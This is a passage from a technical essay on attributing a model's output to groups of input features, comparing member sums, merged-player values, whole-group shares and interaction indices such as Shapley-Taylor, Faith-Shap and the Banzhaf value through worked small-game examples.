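Since every split matches the outputs, choosing one requires another criterion. Li and Zhang look for the split with the smallest total effect size. They write

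v_and(L) = ½v(L) + γ(L) and v_or(L) = ½v(L) − γ(L)

and search for the numbers γ(L), one for each masked input, that minimise

Σ over all T of |I_and(T)| + |I_or(T)|

Statisticians call this kind of penalty the *lasso*. It tends to make many effects exactly zero, which shortens the explanation. Zhou, Tang and colleagues justify it by Occam's razor, and *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (2024) uses the same criterion, treating effects below a threshold as noise. For the two adjectives, the total size is 12 with AND effects alone and 4 with the single OR effect.

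In the four-variable game, the three AND effects of 12, 6 and 3 have a total size of 21. No split can have a smaller total, because the effects must add up to the full output of 21. A split reaches this minimum only if none of its effects is negative. In such a split, any OR effect would give each of its members a positive output on its own, but no variable in this game has a positive output on its own. The three AND effects are therefore the unique sparsest description. With OR effects alone, all 15 non-empty sets would have an effect, and the total size would be 219.

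Li and Zhang also allow small errors in the reconstructed outputs if this shortens the list further. They suggest limiting these errors to 5% of the difference between v(N) and v(∅).

### The whole-group share

Zheng and colleagues define the attribution of a group S as

whole-group share of S = Σ over all T ⊇ S of (|S| / |T|) × (I_and(T) + I_or(T))

An interaction counts towards a group's share only if it includes every member of the group. The share follows the Shapley value, which divides an interaction equally among its |T| variables, so a group of two gets 2/|T| of it. In their example, a model has learned an AND interaction between the five tokens "rain", "-ing", "cats", "and" and "dogs". The group of "rain" and "-ing" gets two fifths of it. An interaction that involves "rain" but not "-ing" adds nothing to the group's share, although it still counts towards the Shapley value of "rain".

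In the four-variable game, {1,2} gets half of the effect of size 12 and all of the effect of size 6, for a total of 12. It gets none of the effect of size 3, because that effect involves variable 2 but not variable 1. If a group has only one member, its whole-group share is that variable's Shapley value.

The Shapley value divides an OR effect equally among its members, just as it does an AND effect. In a random ordering, an OR effect appears when its first member arrives, and each member is equally likely to be first. The member sum of S therefore gives every interaction T, of either kind, a weight of |T∩S|/|T|. For an interaction that includes the whole group, this weight is |S|/|T|, as in the whole-group share. The rest of the sum comes from partial interactions, which include some but not all of the group:

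member sum of S = whole-group share of S + Σ over all partial T of (|T∩S| / |T|) × (I_and(T) + I_or(T))

This is their Theorem 3.4. For {1,2} in the four-variable game, it gives 13 = 12 + 1, where the 1 is variable 2's one-third share of the effect of {2,3,4}.

Theorem 3.6 does the same for one member i of the group:

φ(i) = (1/|S|) × whole-group share of S + Σ over all partial T that contain i of (I_and(T) + I_or(T)) / |T|

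Dividing the share equally gives variables 1 and 2 six points each. Variable 1 has no partial interactions, so its Shapley value is 6. Variable 2 has one, which raises its value to 7.

If a group has no partial interactions, its whole-group share equals its member sum, and all its members have the same Shapley value. In the game, {3,4} is such a group. Its share is 6 + 2 = 8, and variables 3 and 4 get 4 each. Zheng and colleagues use the relative size of the two terms to judge whether a model treats a group as a unit.

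Both theorems are algebraic identities, so a numerical check can show that the software adds up the effects correctly, but not that the definition is a good one. Zheng and colleagues ran such a check of Theorem 3.6 on neural networks and found average errors below one in a million for groups of up to five variables.

### How the split affects the share

Shapley values are the same under every split, but whole-group shares aren't. If we describe the four-variable game with OR effects alone, the sets that include both variables 1 and 2 have these effects:

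| Set | OR effect | Fraction for {1,2} | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2} | −18 | 1 | −18 |
| {1,2,3} | 12 | 2/3 | 8 |
| {1,2,4} | 12 | 2/3 | 8 |
| {1,2,3,4} | −12 | 1/2 | −6 |
| Total | | | −8 |

The group's share changes from 12 to −8, although both descriptions reproduce all sixteen outputs and the member sum is 13 in both cases.

The sparsity criterion rules out −8 in this game, but it doesn't always give a unique answer. Suppose a model's output is the number of words present, out of two. We can describe this as an effect of 1 for each word, or as an AND effect of 1 plus an OR effect of 1 for the pair. Both descriptions have a total size of 2, which is the minimum. The pair's whole-group share is 0 if the search returns the separate effects and 2 if it returns the joint ones. A paper that reports a share should therefore also report the split that produced it, and ideally the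 result of a check for equally sparse alternatives.

### The axioms

Zheng and colleagues list properties that resemble Shapley's axioms:

- *Anonymity.* Relabelling the variables changes no attribution.
- *Symmetry.* If two variables make the same difference to every set of other variables, adding either of them to a group gives the same attribution. A second version applies this to interchangeable groups of equal size.
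- *Additivity.* If v is the sum of two value functions, a group's attribution is the sum of its attributions under the two.
- *Dummy.* A group gets zero if it contains even one variable that never changes the output.

The proof of additivity has a gap. It assumes that the AND part of the combined model is the sum of the AND parts of the separate models, and likewise for the OR parts. This is true if one fixed rule splits every model, for instance by putting everything in the AND part, but it can fail if we choose the sparsest split for each model.

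Suppose three models take the same two input words. The first outputs 1 if word A is present, the second outputs 1 if word B is present, and the third outputs −1 if at least one of them is present. Each model outputs 0 otherwise. The sparsest split for each model gives the pair 0, 0 and −1, respectively. The three outputs sum to 1 if both words are present and 0 otherwise. The sparsest split of this sum is a single AND effect of 1, so the pair gets 1, but additivity requires the sum of its three separate values, which is −1.

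The dummy axiom holds even with the sparsest split, but it is much stricter than Shapley's null-player axiom, which gives zero only to the variable that does nothing. If an analyst adds a comma to the group "raining cats and dogs" and the model ignores it, no interaction includes the comma, so none includes the entire group, and the group's attribution falls to zero. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the group may have a non-zero attribution once the unused variable is removed.

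Counting only interactions that involve the whole group makes some sense for testing whether someone has drawn the group's boundaries correctly. But it's a poor measure of how much a passage mattered, because adding a comma to the passage doesn't change how much its words matter.

Efficiency also takes an unusual form, in which the output equals the group's share, plus the Shapley values of all the variables outside the group, plus the group's partial interactions. For {1,2}, this gives 21 = 12 + 8 + 1, where the last term belongs to neither the group nor the variables outside it. If we also group variables 3 and 4, the two groups get 12 and 8, and one point of the output remains unassigned.

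Whole-group shares satisfy Lee and colleagues' partition invariance once the split is fixed, because the formula doesn't depend on the grouping of the other variables. But their uniqueness theorem doesn't apply, because the shares of the groups in a partition need not add up to the output.

The shortfall is clearest when the group contains every variable. Only one interaction in the four-variable game includes all four, so the entire input gets 12 of the 21 points, while the member sum and the merged-player value are both 21. A larger group can also get less than a smaller one. Adding variable 3 to {1,2} lowers the group's share from 12 to 9, although variable 3 never lowers the model's output.

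### An older interaction index

These results are less surprising if we think of the whole-group share as a measure of interaction. With AND effects alone, it is the same as the *chaining interaction index*, which game theorists already knew when Marichal and Mathonet (2007) wrote *Approximations of Lovász extensions and their induced interaction index*. Zheng and colleagues present their metric as new, but the match follows from two published formulas. *shapiq* (2024), which describes a software package for Shapley interactions, gives the chaining index's weight for a group of s variables joined by t of the n − s others:

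s/(s + t) ÷ C(n, s + t)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k variables from n. Marichal and Mathonet's rule converts this into a weight on I(T) by setting both n and s + t to |T|. C(n, s + t) is then 1, and the weight is |S|/|T|.

*shapiq* distinguishes *generalised values* from interaction indices. A generalised value is the average change in output when a whole group joins the variables already present. An interaction index subtracts the contributions of the group's smaller subsets, leaving the effect of combining all its members. The whole-group share is therefore closer to a measure of cooperation than of total contribution, which is why the entire input isn't credited with the entire output.

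The dummy axiom also has a precedent in work on interaction indices. *An interaction index for multichoice games* (2018) describes axioms that Grabisch and Roubens proposed for these indices in 1999. One of them assigns zero to any group of two or more players that includes a player who adds the same amount to every set of others. This rule is natural for measuring cooperation, since three people aren't all working together if one of them works independently. It is strange only when the result is used as the group's total credit.

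### Which conflict the theorem explains

Zheng and colleagues start from a change of partition. In Definition 3.1, they define a conflict as a difference between a group's attribution as one variable and the sum of its members' attributions as separate variables. Zhou, Tang and colleagues describe the same comparison for three stones. They replace the three with a single variable, which leaves n − 2 variables, and recalculate the attributions. For Shapley values, this gives the merged-player value.

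Theorem 3.4 compares the member sum with something else. The whole-group share uses interactions between the original variables and involves no calculation with the group as one player. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the conflict in Definition 3.1 unless the two differences have the same cause. The following calculation, which appears in neither paper, shows that they don't. It divides the credit of {1,2} by interaction, with variables 3 and 4 left separate:

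| Interaction | Effect | Member sum | Whole-group share | Merged-player value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2,3,4} | 12 | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| {1,2} | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| {2,3,4} | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 21 | 13 | 12 | 11 |

The partial interaction {2,3,4} causes the whole difference between 13 and 12. By the gap formula, the difference between 13 and 11 comes entirely from {1,2,3,4}, which includes the whole group.

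The group {3,4} shows the problem more clearly. It has no partial interactions, and Zheng and colleagues conclude in Corollary 3.5 that such a group has no conflict. Its member sum and whole-group share are both 8. But if we merge variables 3 and 4, leave the others separate and recalculate, the group gets 12/3 + 3/2 = 5.5. By Definition 3.1, its conflict is therefore 2.5, larger than the conflict of 2 for {1,2}.

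The example with "raining" has the same problem. Suppose the only effect is worth 20 points and requires all five tokens. The whole-group share of "rain" and "-ing" is 8, the same as their member sum. If we treat "raining" as one variable, the effect is split among four variables, so the word gets 5. Partial interactions can't explain the change, because the model has none.

Partial interactions can matter in larger groups. This table shows what fraction of an effect goes to the group {1,2,3} when variable 4 remains separate:

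| Variables in the interaction | Member sum | Whole-group share | Merged-player value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 and 4 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1, 2 and 4 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 |

Merging changes the credit only for interactions that involve at least two group members and at least one variable outside the group. These interactions need not include the whole group, so a model can have either partial interactions or a conflict in the sense of Definition 3.1 without the other.

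Game theorists had already distinguished the two ways of treating a group that acts as a unit. *shapiq* calls a group a *partnership* if it affects the output only when all its members are present, as {3,4} does in the game. The chaining index gives a partnership an amount proportional to one member's value, here 2 × 4 = 8. The Shapley interaction index, another measure of joint effects, gives it the value it would have as a single player, here 5.5. Both amounts describe the same partnership, so the difference between them can't be evidence that the model uses its members separately.

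One could rescue the argument by reading Definition 3.1 more loosely, so that a group's attribution under the new partition means its whole-group share. Theorem 3.4 would then explain the conflict correctly. But this reading no longer addresses how Shapley values change when someone changes the units, and it makes the conflict a consequence of the new metric. The interaction effects depend on the model, the masking and the split. Whether they add up to a conflict also depends on which group attribution we compare with the sum of its members' attributions.

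Theorem 3.4 is still useful for finding how much of a group's member sum comes from interactions that include the whole group, but it doesn't explain why a word's Shapley value changed after its tokens were merged. To explain that change, an analyst needs to look for interactions that combine two or more of the word's tokens with other words, including those that Theorem 3.4 treats as free of conflict.

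## Fifth view: report interactions instead of a group total

If explaining a group's total requires going back to the separate interactions, an explanation could list the interactions and leave out the total. The main reason is that very different models can give a group the same total. For example, two words might each add 5 points in one model, but in another add 10 points together and nothing separately. The pair's member sum and merged-player value are 10 in both models, but masking one word lowers the output by 5 points in the first model and by 10 in the second.

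Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, give examples from a language model that reads the first two sentences of a film review and predicts the probability that the review is positive. In a review that begins "I have Never forgot this movie", the words "Never" and "forgot" each get a negative value, but their interaction is 0.818. In another review, "only" and "good" each get a positive value, but their interaction is −0.375. A single total for either phrase would hide the fact that the interaction has the opposite sign to the individual values. Tsai and colleagues chose these examples because they were interesting, so the examples don't show how often such reversals happen.

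*Feature Importance* (2023) goes further and questions whether importance should be additive when variables interact. Grabisch and Roubens (1999) raised a similar concern in game theory. In *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*, they point out that a player's Shapley value is only an average of what the player adds, and doesn't explain why that average is large.

### The Shapley interaction index

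Take two variables i and j, and a set Q of other variables that are already present. The extra output from having both, beyond what each adds separately, is

D(Q) = v(Q ∪ {i,j}) − v(Q ∪ {i}) − v(Q ∪ {j}) + v(Q)

If Q is empty, D(Q) is the interaction effect I({i,j}). Grabisch and Roubens's *Shapley interaction index* is a weighted average of D(Q) over different sets Q. In *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019) describe the weights with a random ordering. They fuse i and j into one artificial player, shuffle the players, and calculate D for the set of players that come before the fused one.

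For {1,2} in the four-variable game, D is 6 if the pair comes first or second. If it comes last, D is 21 − 0 − 3 + 0 = 18. The average is 10. The same calculation works for larger sets, and interaction effects give a short formula:

Shapley interaction index of S = Σ over all T ⊇ S of I(T) / (|T| − |S| + 1)

The effect of 12 involves the fused pair {1,2} and two other players, so the pair gets a third of it, which is 4. The pair also gets all of its own effect of 6, for a total of 10.

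The merged-player value of {1,2} averages over the same orderings but gives 11, because it counts everything the pair adds. When the pair comes last, it adds 21, of which variable 2 would have added 3 without variable 1. The index subtracts that 3, so it measures how much more the variables add together than separately.

A group's total and its interaction index can even have opposite signs. In the review "This movie is boring and disappointing", the score is −4 if either or both adjectives are present. The pair's merged-player value is −4, but its interaction index is +4, because the second criticism doesn't lower the score any further. Two words that each add 5 points regardless of context have an index of 0, although they clearly matter. Kucharczuk and Skibski list the index among the group versions of the Shapley value, but it extends the Shapley value only in that the two agree for single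 variables.

Grabisch and Roubens show that only this index satisfies linearity, symmetry, a dummy axiom, agreement with the Shapley value for single variables, and a recursive axiom. For a pair of variables i and j, the recursive axiom requires the index to equal the Shapley value of i when j is always present minus the Shapley value of i when j is always absent. In the game, variable 1 has a Shapley value of 10 when variable 2 is always present and 0 when variable 2 is always absent, so the index for the pair is 10.

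The Shapley values of the single variables already add up to the output, so including the pairs' values makes the total differ from it. In the game, the single variables add up to 21 and the pairs add another 34.5. The excess can grow without limit. If a model outputs 1 only when all n words are present, each pair gets 1/(n − 1) and the pairs together get n/2, so with 20 words the pairs' values sum to ten times the output.

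One way to restore the total in an explanation of single variables and pairs is to subtract half of each pair's value from each of its members. *n-Shapley values*, which *SHAP-IQ* (2023) lists among its indices, do this. But in the game, it lowers variable 1's value from 6 to −3. According to *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, whether to take the total over single variables or over all the listed sets depends on context.

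### The Shapley-Taylor index

Dhamdhere and colleagues want the values in the explanation to add up to the total being explained. The analyst first chooses an order k, the size of the largest sets in the explanation. A set with fewer than k members gets only its own interaction effect. The method divides each effect that involves more than k variables equally among the size-k subsets of those variables, which also keep their own effects.

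With k = 2, the effect of 12 is split among six pairs, so {1,2} gets 2 + 6 = 8. With k = 3, the effect of 12 goes to the four sets of three variables, so {1,2} gets 6. The values add up to 21 in both cases.

This is the only index that satisfies linearity, symmetry, the dummy axiom, efficiency over all the listed sets, and an *interaction distribution* axiom. When a model has a single interaction effect, on a set T, the last axiom gives zero to every smaller subset of T with fewer than k members, so that small sets don't get credit for large interactions.

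Dhamdhere and colleagues acknowledge that sets of size k get a mixture of effects, and that a larger k reduces this problem but makes the explanation longer. Tsai and colleagues give an example where the mixture is misleading. Eleven people work on a task that needs at least two. Each contributes 1, but each pair loses 0.1 through friction, so the full team produces 11 − 5.5 = 5.5. With k = 2, the Shapley-Taylor index gives each person 0, because nobody achieves anything alone. The 55 pairs share the 5.5, so each gets +0.1, even though working in pairs causes the loss.

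### Faith-Shap

Tsai and colleagues treat an explanation as a simplified model of v. An explanation of order ℓ gives a value E(T) to every set T of up to ℓ variables, and its prediction for a masked input is the sum of the values of all the sets that are fully present. Their index, Faith-Shap, chooses the values that minimise

Σ over all S of μ(S) × ( v(S) − Σ over T ⊆ S with |T| ≤ ℓ of E(T) )²

The prediction must be exact for the original input and for the fully masked one, so the values add up to the output. For any other set of s variables out of n, the weight μ(S) is proportional to (n − 1) / ( C(n, s) × s × (n − s) ). With ℓ = 1, these weights produce the ordinary Shapley values. Tsai and colleagues prove that Faith-Shap is the only index that is a best fit under some weighting and satisfies linearity, symmetry, the dummy axiom and efficiency. In the eleven-person example, Faith-Shap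 gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.091, which is close to the true friction.

Zheng and colleagues describe Faith-Shap as a method that reduces the conflict between a group and its members by using a squared loss to push v(S) towards the member sum. But v(S) is the model's output and stays fixed while the fit adjusts the values of the sets. The loss also compares v(S) with the member sum only when ℓ = 1, and the result is then just the Shapley value. At higher orders, which are the purpose of the method, the sum includes interaction terms. In the four-variable game, fitting with ℓ = 1 leaves the conflict unchanged, with v({1,2}) at 6 and the member sum at 13.

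To fit the model's outputs well, Faith-Shap with ℓ = 2 gives all four variables in the game negative values, although no variable ever lowers the output. The pairs' values add up to 32.1, and the negative values bring the total back down to 21. A single variable's value therefore makes sense only alongside the values of the pairs that contain it. The fit is still rough for some inputs. For {2,3,4}, it predicts 6.6, while the model's output is 3.

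### Joint Shapley values

*Joint Shapley values* (Harris, Pymar and Rowat, 2021) lets variables arrive in sets of up to k, not just one at a time. At each step, every such set of missing variables is equally likely to arrive next, and the set that arrives gets credit for the whole change in output. Since each sequence of arrivals ends with the full input, the values add up to the output. For a given k, these values are the only ones that satisfy joint versions of the linearity, null, efficiency, anonymity and symmetry axioms.

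Joint Shapley values measure what a group of inputs contributes, whether or not the inputs interact. If the model ignores a comma, the other three indices give zero to the pair of that comma and a useful word. The pair's joint Shapley value still includes what the word contributes when the two are added at the same time.

The four indices give these values in the four-variable game when the explanation covers single variables and pairs:

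| Set | Shapley interaction | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap | Joint Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 6 | 0 | −2.4 | 3.93 |
| {2} | 7 | 0 | −2.9 | 4.62 |
| {3}, {4}, each | 4 | 0 | −2.9 | 2.88 |
| {1,2} | 10 | 8 | 9.6 | 1.73 |
| {1,3}, {1,4}, each | 4 | 2 | 3.6 | 1.03 |
| {2,3}, {2,4}, each | 5.5 | 3 | 5.1 | 1.08 |
| {3,4} | 5.5 | 3 | 5.1 | 0.72 |
| Total | 55.5 | 21 | 21 | 21 |

The joint Shapley value of {1,2} is low, at 1.73, because variables 1 and 2 arrive as a pair in only 18% of sequences. When they do, they add 9.75 on average. In the other sequences, the credit goes to single variables and other pairs. Reading 1.73 as the worth of the pair would therefore badly underestimate it.

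### The cost of listing sets

The number of possible sets doubles with every added variable. Limiting the size of the sets helps, but not enough for long texts. A text of 100 words has 4,950 pairs of words and about 79 million sets of up to five. As with Shapley values, an exact calculation also needs v for every masked input, even if the explanation includes only pairs.

Sampling reduces the number of model runs. An exact calculation for a review of 15 words would take 32,768 runs. With sampling, Tsai and colleagues needed about 890 runs to estimate the pair values of Faith-Shap to a fixed accuracy, 2,780 for Shapley-Taylor and 3,960 for the Shapley interaction index. They estimated Faith-Shap by regression and the other two from random orderings, so part of the difference may come from the estimation method.

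As a shortcut, Dhamdhere and colleagues calculate interactions only among the variables with large individual attributions. This can miss a word whose positive and negative effects cancel out, even though a list of interactions should reveal such words.

### Sparse methods for language models

Newer methods avoid checking every set by assuming that only a few interactions matter. SPEX (Kang and colleagues, 2025) searches for the important ones and can handle about 1,000 variables. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports that SPEX needs about 20,000 model runs to find interactions of up to five variables among 100. That is a tiny fraction of the possible sets, but still a lot of computation for a large language model.

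ProxySPEX also assumes that a large interaction among several variables usually comes with large interactions among some of their subsets. The software masks random selections of the input, records the model's outputs, and trains a series of small decision trees to predict those outputs based on which variables were left unmasked. Such trees are good at finding nested interactions from limited data, and the software can read the interactions from them without running the language model again. It keeps only the largest terms. In tests on film reviews and image captions, about 200 terms were enough to match the accuracy of the full list.

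Butler and colleagues tested the method on four tasks:

| Task | Model | Variables per input |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | DistilBERT | 256 to 512 words |
| Questions about a paragraph (DROP) | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 256 to 512 words |
| Questions about Wikipedia articles (HotpotQA) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 64 to 128 sentences |
| Matching images with captions (MS-COCO) | CLIP | 60 to 85 image patches and words |

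Accuracy here is R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the explanation predicts, measured on 1,000 masked versions of each input. ProxySPEX scored about 15% to 25% higher on average than the lasso, here a sparse linear model with no interactions. On the film reviews and image captions, it matched SPEX with about a tenth of the model runs. The largest budget in the comparison was still 36,864 runs for a 512-word review.

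R² mostly measures how well an explanation predicts outputs for heavily masked inputs. Random masking keeps each word with probability one half, so nearly every masked version of a 512-word review has between 220 and 290 words left. An explanation can predict those outputs well and still be wrong about the output for the complete review, which Faith-Shap has to match exactly. Another test partly addresses this concern by removing the variables that each explanation ranks as most influential from the complete input. Removing the variables ranked highest by ProxySPEX changed the output over 20% more than removing those ranked highest by methods without interactions.

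Also, the terms in ProxySPEX's list are *Fourier coefficients*, not interaction effects in the sense of I(T). The coefficient of T is the average of v over all masked inputs, with the sign of v flipped when an odd number of T's members are present. Such coefficients can look nested even if the model responds only to a whole phrase. In the four-variable game, for example, the effect of 12 spreads over all sixteen subsets of the variables, each with a coefficient of 0.75 or −0.75.

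This weakens the evidence that language models build large interactions out of smaller ones. Butler and colleagues took the sets of variables with the largest coefficients for a sample of inputs and dropped one variable from each set. More than 80% of the resulting smaller sets also had coefficients among the largest. A single joint effect would produce the same pattern. The method can use the pattern whatever its cause, and published formulas convert the coefficients into Shapley values or Faith-Shap interaction values. But a pair's appearance in the raw list doesn't show that the model uses the pair on its own.

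### How much a reader can use

A complete list of effects can be short. The four-variable game has three interaction effects, and they reproduce all sixteen outputs. Each of the four indices uses ten numbers for single variables and pairs, and still loses information. If a model has few effects, listing them is shorter and more accurate than summarising them with an index.

Interactions are harder to report for long texts, since a 100-word text has 5,050 values for single words and pairs alone. A list of 200 terms may suit an engineer looking for the cause of a mistake, but few loan applicants would read it. Butler and colleagues judge their lists by how well they predict outputs and identify influential variables, which doesn't measure whether people understand them.

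The entries also overlap, so someone who asks how much "raining cats and dogs" mattered has to decide what to do with an effect that combines those words with "outside". Zheng and colleagues contrast metrics that separate the effects of overlapping sets with an attribution that merges them into one score. Readers of a list of interactions have to do the merging themselves, which means choosing again between member sums, merged-player values and whole-group shares.

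For most readers, a better format is a total with its largest components. For {1,2}, an explanation could give the merged-player value of 11, made up of 6 from the pair's own effect, 4 from the effect of all four variables, and 1 from the effect that leaves out variable 1. If there are many more effects, the explanation could list the largest few and add up the remaining positive and negative effects separately so that they don't cancel.

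## Where the definitions disagree, worked on small models

A group's total can be defined as its member sum, its merged-player value or its whole-group share. Three variables are enough to compare these definitions by hand. Each of x₁, x₂ and x₃ is 1 when its variable is present and 0 when it is absent. The group is {1,2}, and variable 3 stands alone. Models with "and" or "or" output 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The values below are original calculations, not results from the papers.

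| Model | Member sum | Merged-player value | Whole-group share, AND effects only | Whole-group share, sparsest split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ + x₃ | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 to 2 |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| x₁x₃ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| (x₁ or x₂) and x₃ | 1/3 | 1/2 | −2/3 | −2/3 to 1/3 |
| x₁ or x₂ | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| x₁ or x₂ or x₃ | 2/3 | 1/2 | −1/3 | 2/3 |

The whole-group share has two columns because it depends on how we split v into AND and OR effects. The last column uses the split with the smallest total effect size, and gives a range where several splits tie. The Owen values of variables 1 and 2 always add up to the merged-player value, so we don't list them separately.

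### Complements and substitutes

Variables 1 and 2 are complements in x₁x₂x₃, since neither affects the output without the other. Merging them lowers their combined credit from 2/3 to 1/2. In "(x₁ or x₂) and x₃" they are substitutes, and merging them raises their combined credit from 1/3 to 1/2.

The substitutes, variables 1 and 2, get little credit as separate players because the output rises to 1 when variable 3 and either one of them are present. Variable 3 completes that combination whenever at least one of them comes before it, which happens in four of the six orders. It therefore gets 2/3, and variables 1 and 2 get 1/6 each. Once variables 1 and 2 are merged, variable 3 comes second in one of the two possible orders, so the two players split the credit equally.

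It would be wrong to conclude that merging always helps substitutes. In the last model, any one of the three variables is enough, and merging two of them lowers their credit from 2/3 to 1/2. The late-payment example had the same form. What matters is how variable 3 affects the interaction between the other two. By the gap formula, merging changes the pair's credit by −1/6 of I({1,2,3}), which is the interaction between variables 1 and 2 when variable 3 is present, minus their interaction when it is absent:

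| Model | Interaction with 3 present | Interaction with 3 absent | I({1,2,3}) | Effect of merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂x₃ | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1/6 |
| (x₁ or x₂) and x₃ | −1 | 0 | −1 | +1/6 |
| x₁ or x₂ | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ or x₂ or x₃ | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1/6 |

Merging two synonyms in a review therefore raises their combined Shapley value if they matter only when a third word is present, and lowers it if the third word is another synonym.

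### Opposite models with the same totals

The models x₁x₂x₃ and "x₁ or x₂ or x₃" have the same member sum, the same merged-player value and the same whole-group share under the sparsest split. But masking variable 1 in the complete input lowers the output from 1 to 0 in the first model and has no effect in the second. An engineer therefore couldn't use any of these totals to tell which words a prediction could do without.

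The whole-group share is the same for both models because it adds AND and OR effects together. The first model has a single AND effect of 1, the second has a single OR effect of 1, and the group gets two thirds of the effect in each case. Reporting which type of effect the share comes from would distinguish the models.

The Union Shapley value, which Kucharczuk and Skibski use for networks, does distinguish the two models. It averages how much the output falls when the whole group leaves, and gives {1,2} a value of 1/3 when all three variables are necessary and 5/6 when any one is enough. This difference makes sense because removing two variables lowers the output no more than removing one in the first model, but considerably more in the second. However, adding variable 3's value of 1/3 gives totals of 2/3 and 7/6, although both models output 1.

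### Joint use is not total contribution

In the additive model, variables 1 and 2 contribute 2 of the 3 points, but their whole-group share is 0 when computed from AND effects alone. In x₁x₃, the pair also gets 0, even though variable 1 is essential, because the model ignores variable 2. A share of 0 here means that the model has no interaction involving both variables, not that the pair is unimportant.

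A phrase can therefore determine a prediction and still have a share of zero. The member sum and the merged-player value count its contribution, but they don't show whether the model uses all of the phrase's words. For example, the merged-player value of {1,2} is 1/2 in both x₁x₂x₃, which uses both members, and x₁x₃, which uses only one.

### One model, two descriptions

The model "x₁ or x₂" has the same form as the review with two critical adjectives. We can write its value function as a single OR effect of 1, which gives the pair a whole-group share of +1. We can also write the same function as AND effects of 1 for each variable and −1 for the pair, which gives the pair a share of −1.

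The −1 reflects the fact that the second variable adds nothing once the first is present, and the +1 reflects the single signal that the two carry between them. Both numbers are meaningful, but they have opposite signs, so anyone reporting the group's attribution has to choose between them.

Zheng and colleagues' sparsity criterion selects a share of +1, because the total effect size is 1 for the OR description and 3 for the AND description. If we instead set all the adjustable numbers γ(L) to zero, half of v goes into each part and the share is 0. The share therefore depends on both the model and a preference for short descriptions.

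When the two variables are even slightly less than perfect substitutes, more than one description is equally sparse. Suppose either variable alone gives an output of 1, but both together give 1.5. The output could consist of 0.5 for each variable plus an OR effect of 0.5, which makes the share 0.5, or of an OR effect of 1 plus an AND effect of 0.5, which makes the share 1.5. Both descriptions have a total size of 1.5, the smallest possible.

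In "(x₁ or x₂) and x₃", a tie changes the sign:

| Description | Effects | Total size | Whole-group share of {1,2} |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND only | {1,3}: 1, {2,3}: 1, {1,2,3}: −1 | 3 | −2/3 |
| OR only | {1,2}: 1, {3}: 1, {1,2,3}: −1 | 3 | 1/3 |

No split has a total size below 3. Each description has three effects, so counting them doesn't break the tie. Mixtures of the two descriptions also have a size of 3, and they can produce any share between −2/3 and 1/3. Two correct runs of the same search could therefore give opposite answers about whether the pair raised or lowered the output. The model could represent a sentence with two synonyms and a word that gives them their meaning, so it isn't an unusual case.

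### The Banzhaf value and mergers of two

The member sum and the merged-player value differ because merging players can change their total Shapley value. With the Banzhaf value, when only two players merge, the merged pair gets the sum of its members' values. Game theorists call this property *2-efficiency*, and Lehrer made it an axiom in *An axiomatization of the Banzhaf value* (1988).

The lecture notes *Applied Cooperative Game Theory* also give a weaker axiom, that merging two players must never lower their total. The Shapley value fails even this axiom, since the total for two complementary players falls from 2/3 to 1/2 when they merge.

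The reason lies in how the Banzhaf value divides an interaction effect. Zheng and colleagues write the value as

B(i) = Σ over all T that contain i of I(T) / 2^(|T| − 1)

If T contains both i and j, merging them reduces the number of players in T by one, so the merged player's share of I(T) is twice what each of them had before, which equals their old total. If T contains only one of the two, the number of players in T stays the same and so does the share. The Shapley value divides I(T) by |T| instead, and reducing |T| by one doubles a share only when |T| is 2.

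When T contains three or more members of the group, their Banzhaf values sum to less than the merged player's value. If a is the number of group members in T, the merged player's value is 2^(a − 1) times a single member's value, while the sum is only a times that value. The two are equal when a is 1 or 2. The sum is 3/4 of the merged player's value with three members and 1/2 with four. In the contract example, each of the 20 necessary words has a Banzhaf value of 1/2^19. The values of the 19 words in the clause sum to about 0.00004, while the clause as one player has a value of 0.5.

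Merging two players preserves their total but can change the values of the other players, so merging three players in two steps may not preserve the total of the original three. In x₁x₂x₃, each variable starts with a value of 1/4. Merging variables 1 and 2 gives the pair a value of 1/2, but it also raises variable 3 to 1/2. Merging the pair with variable 3 then gives 1, the sum of those two values, whereas the three original values sum to 3/4.

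For the same reason, the Banzhaf value isn't partition invariant. In the four-variable game, variables 1 and 2 have Banzhaf values of 4.5 and 5.25, and the group {1,2} gets their sum, 9.75. Merging variables 3 and 4 as well raises the value of {1,2} to 13.5.

### The impossibility theorem

The Banzhaf value is neutral to collusion but not efficient. *Efficiency and collusion neutrality in cooperative games and networks* (van den Brink, 2012) proves that a rule can have both properties only if it gives credit to players who contribute nothing.

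The theorem concerns rules that assign a number f(i; v) to every player i in every game v, where the set of players is fixed and v(∅) is 0. Players can *collude*, which means that they bind themselves to act as one. van den Brink (2009), in *Comparable Axiomatizations of the Myerson Value, the Restricted Banzhaf Value, Hierarchical Outcomes*, defines the game after players i and j collude as

v_ij(S) = v(S) if S contains both i and j, and v(S∖{i,j}) otherwise

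Each partner counts only when the other is present. No rule satisfies all three of these conditions for every game with three or more players:

- *Efficiency.* The values add up to v(N).
- *Null player property.* A player who never changes v gets zero.
- *Collusion neutrality.* For every pair, f(i; v_ij) + f(j; v_ij) = f(i; v) + f(j; v).

With only two players there is no conflict, because efficiency already fixes their total.

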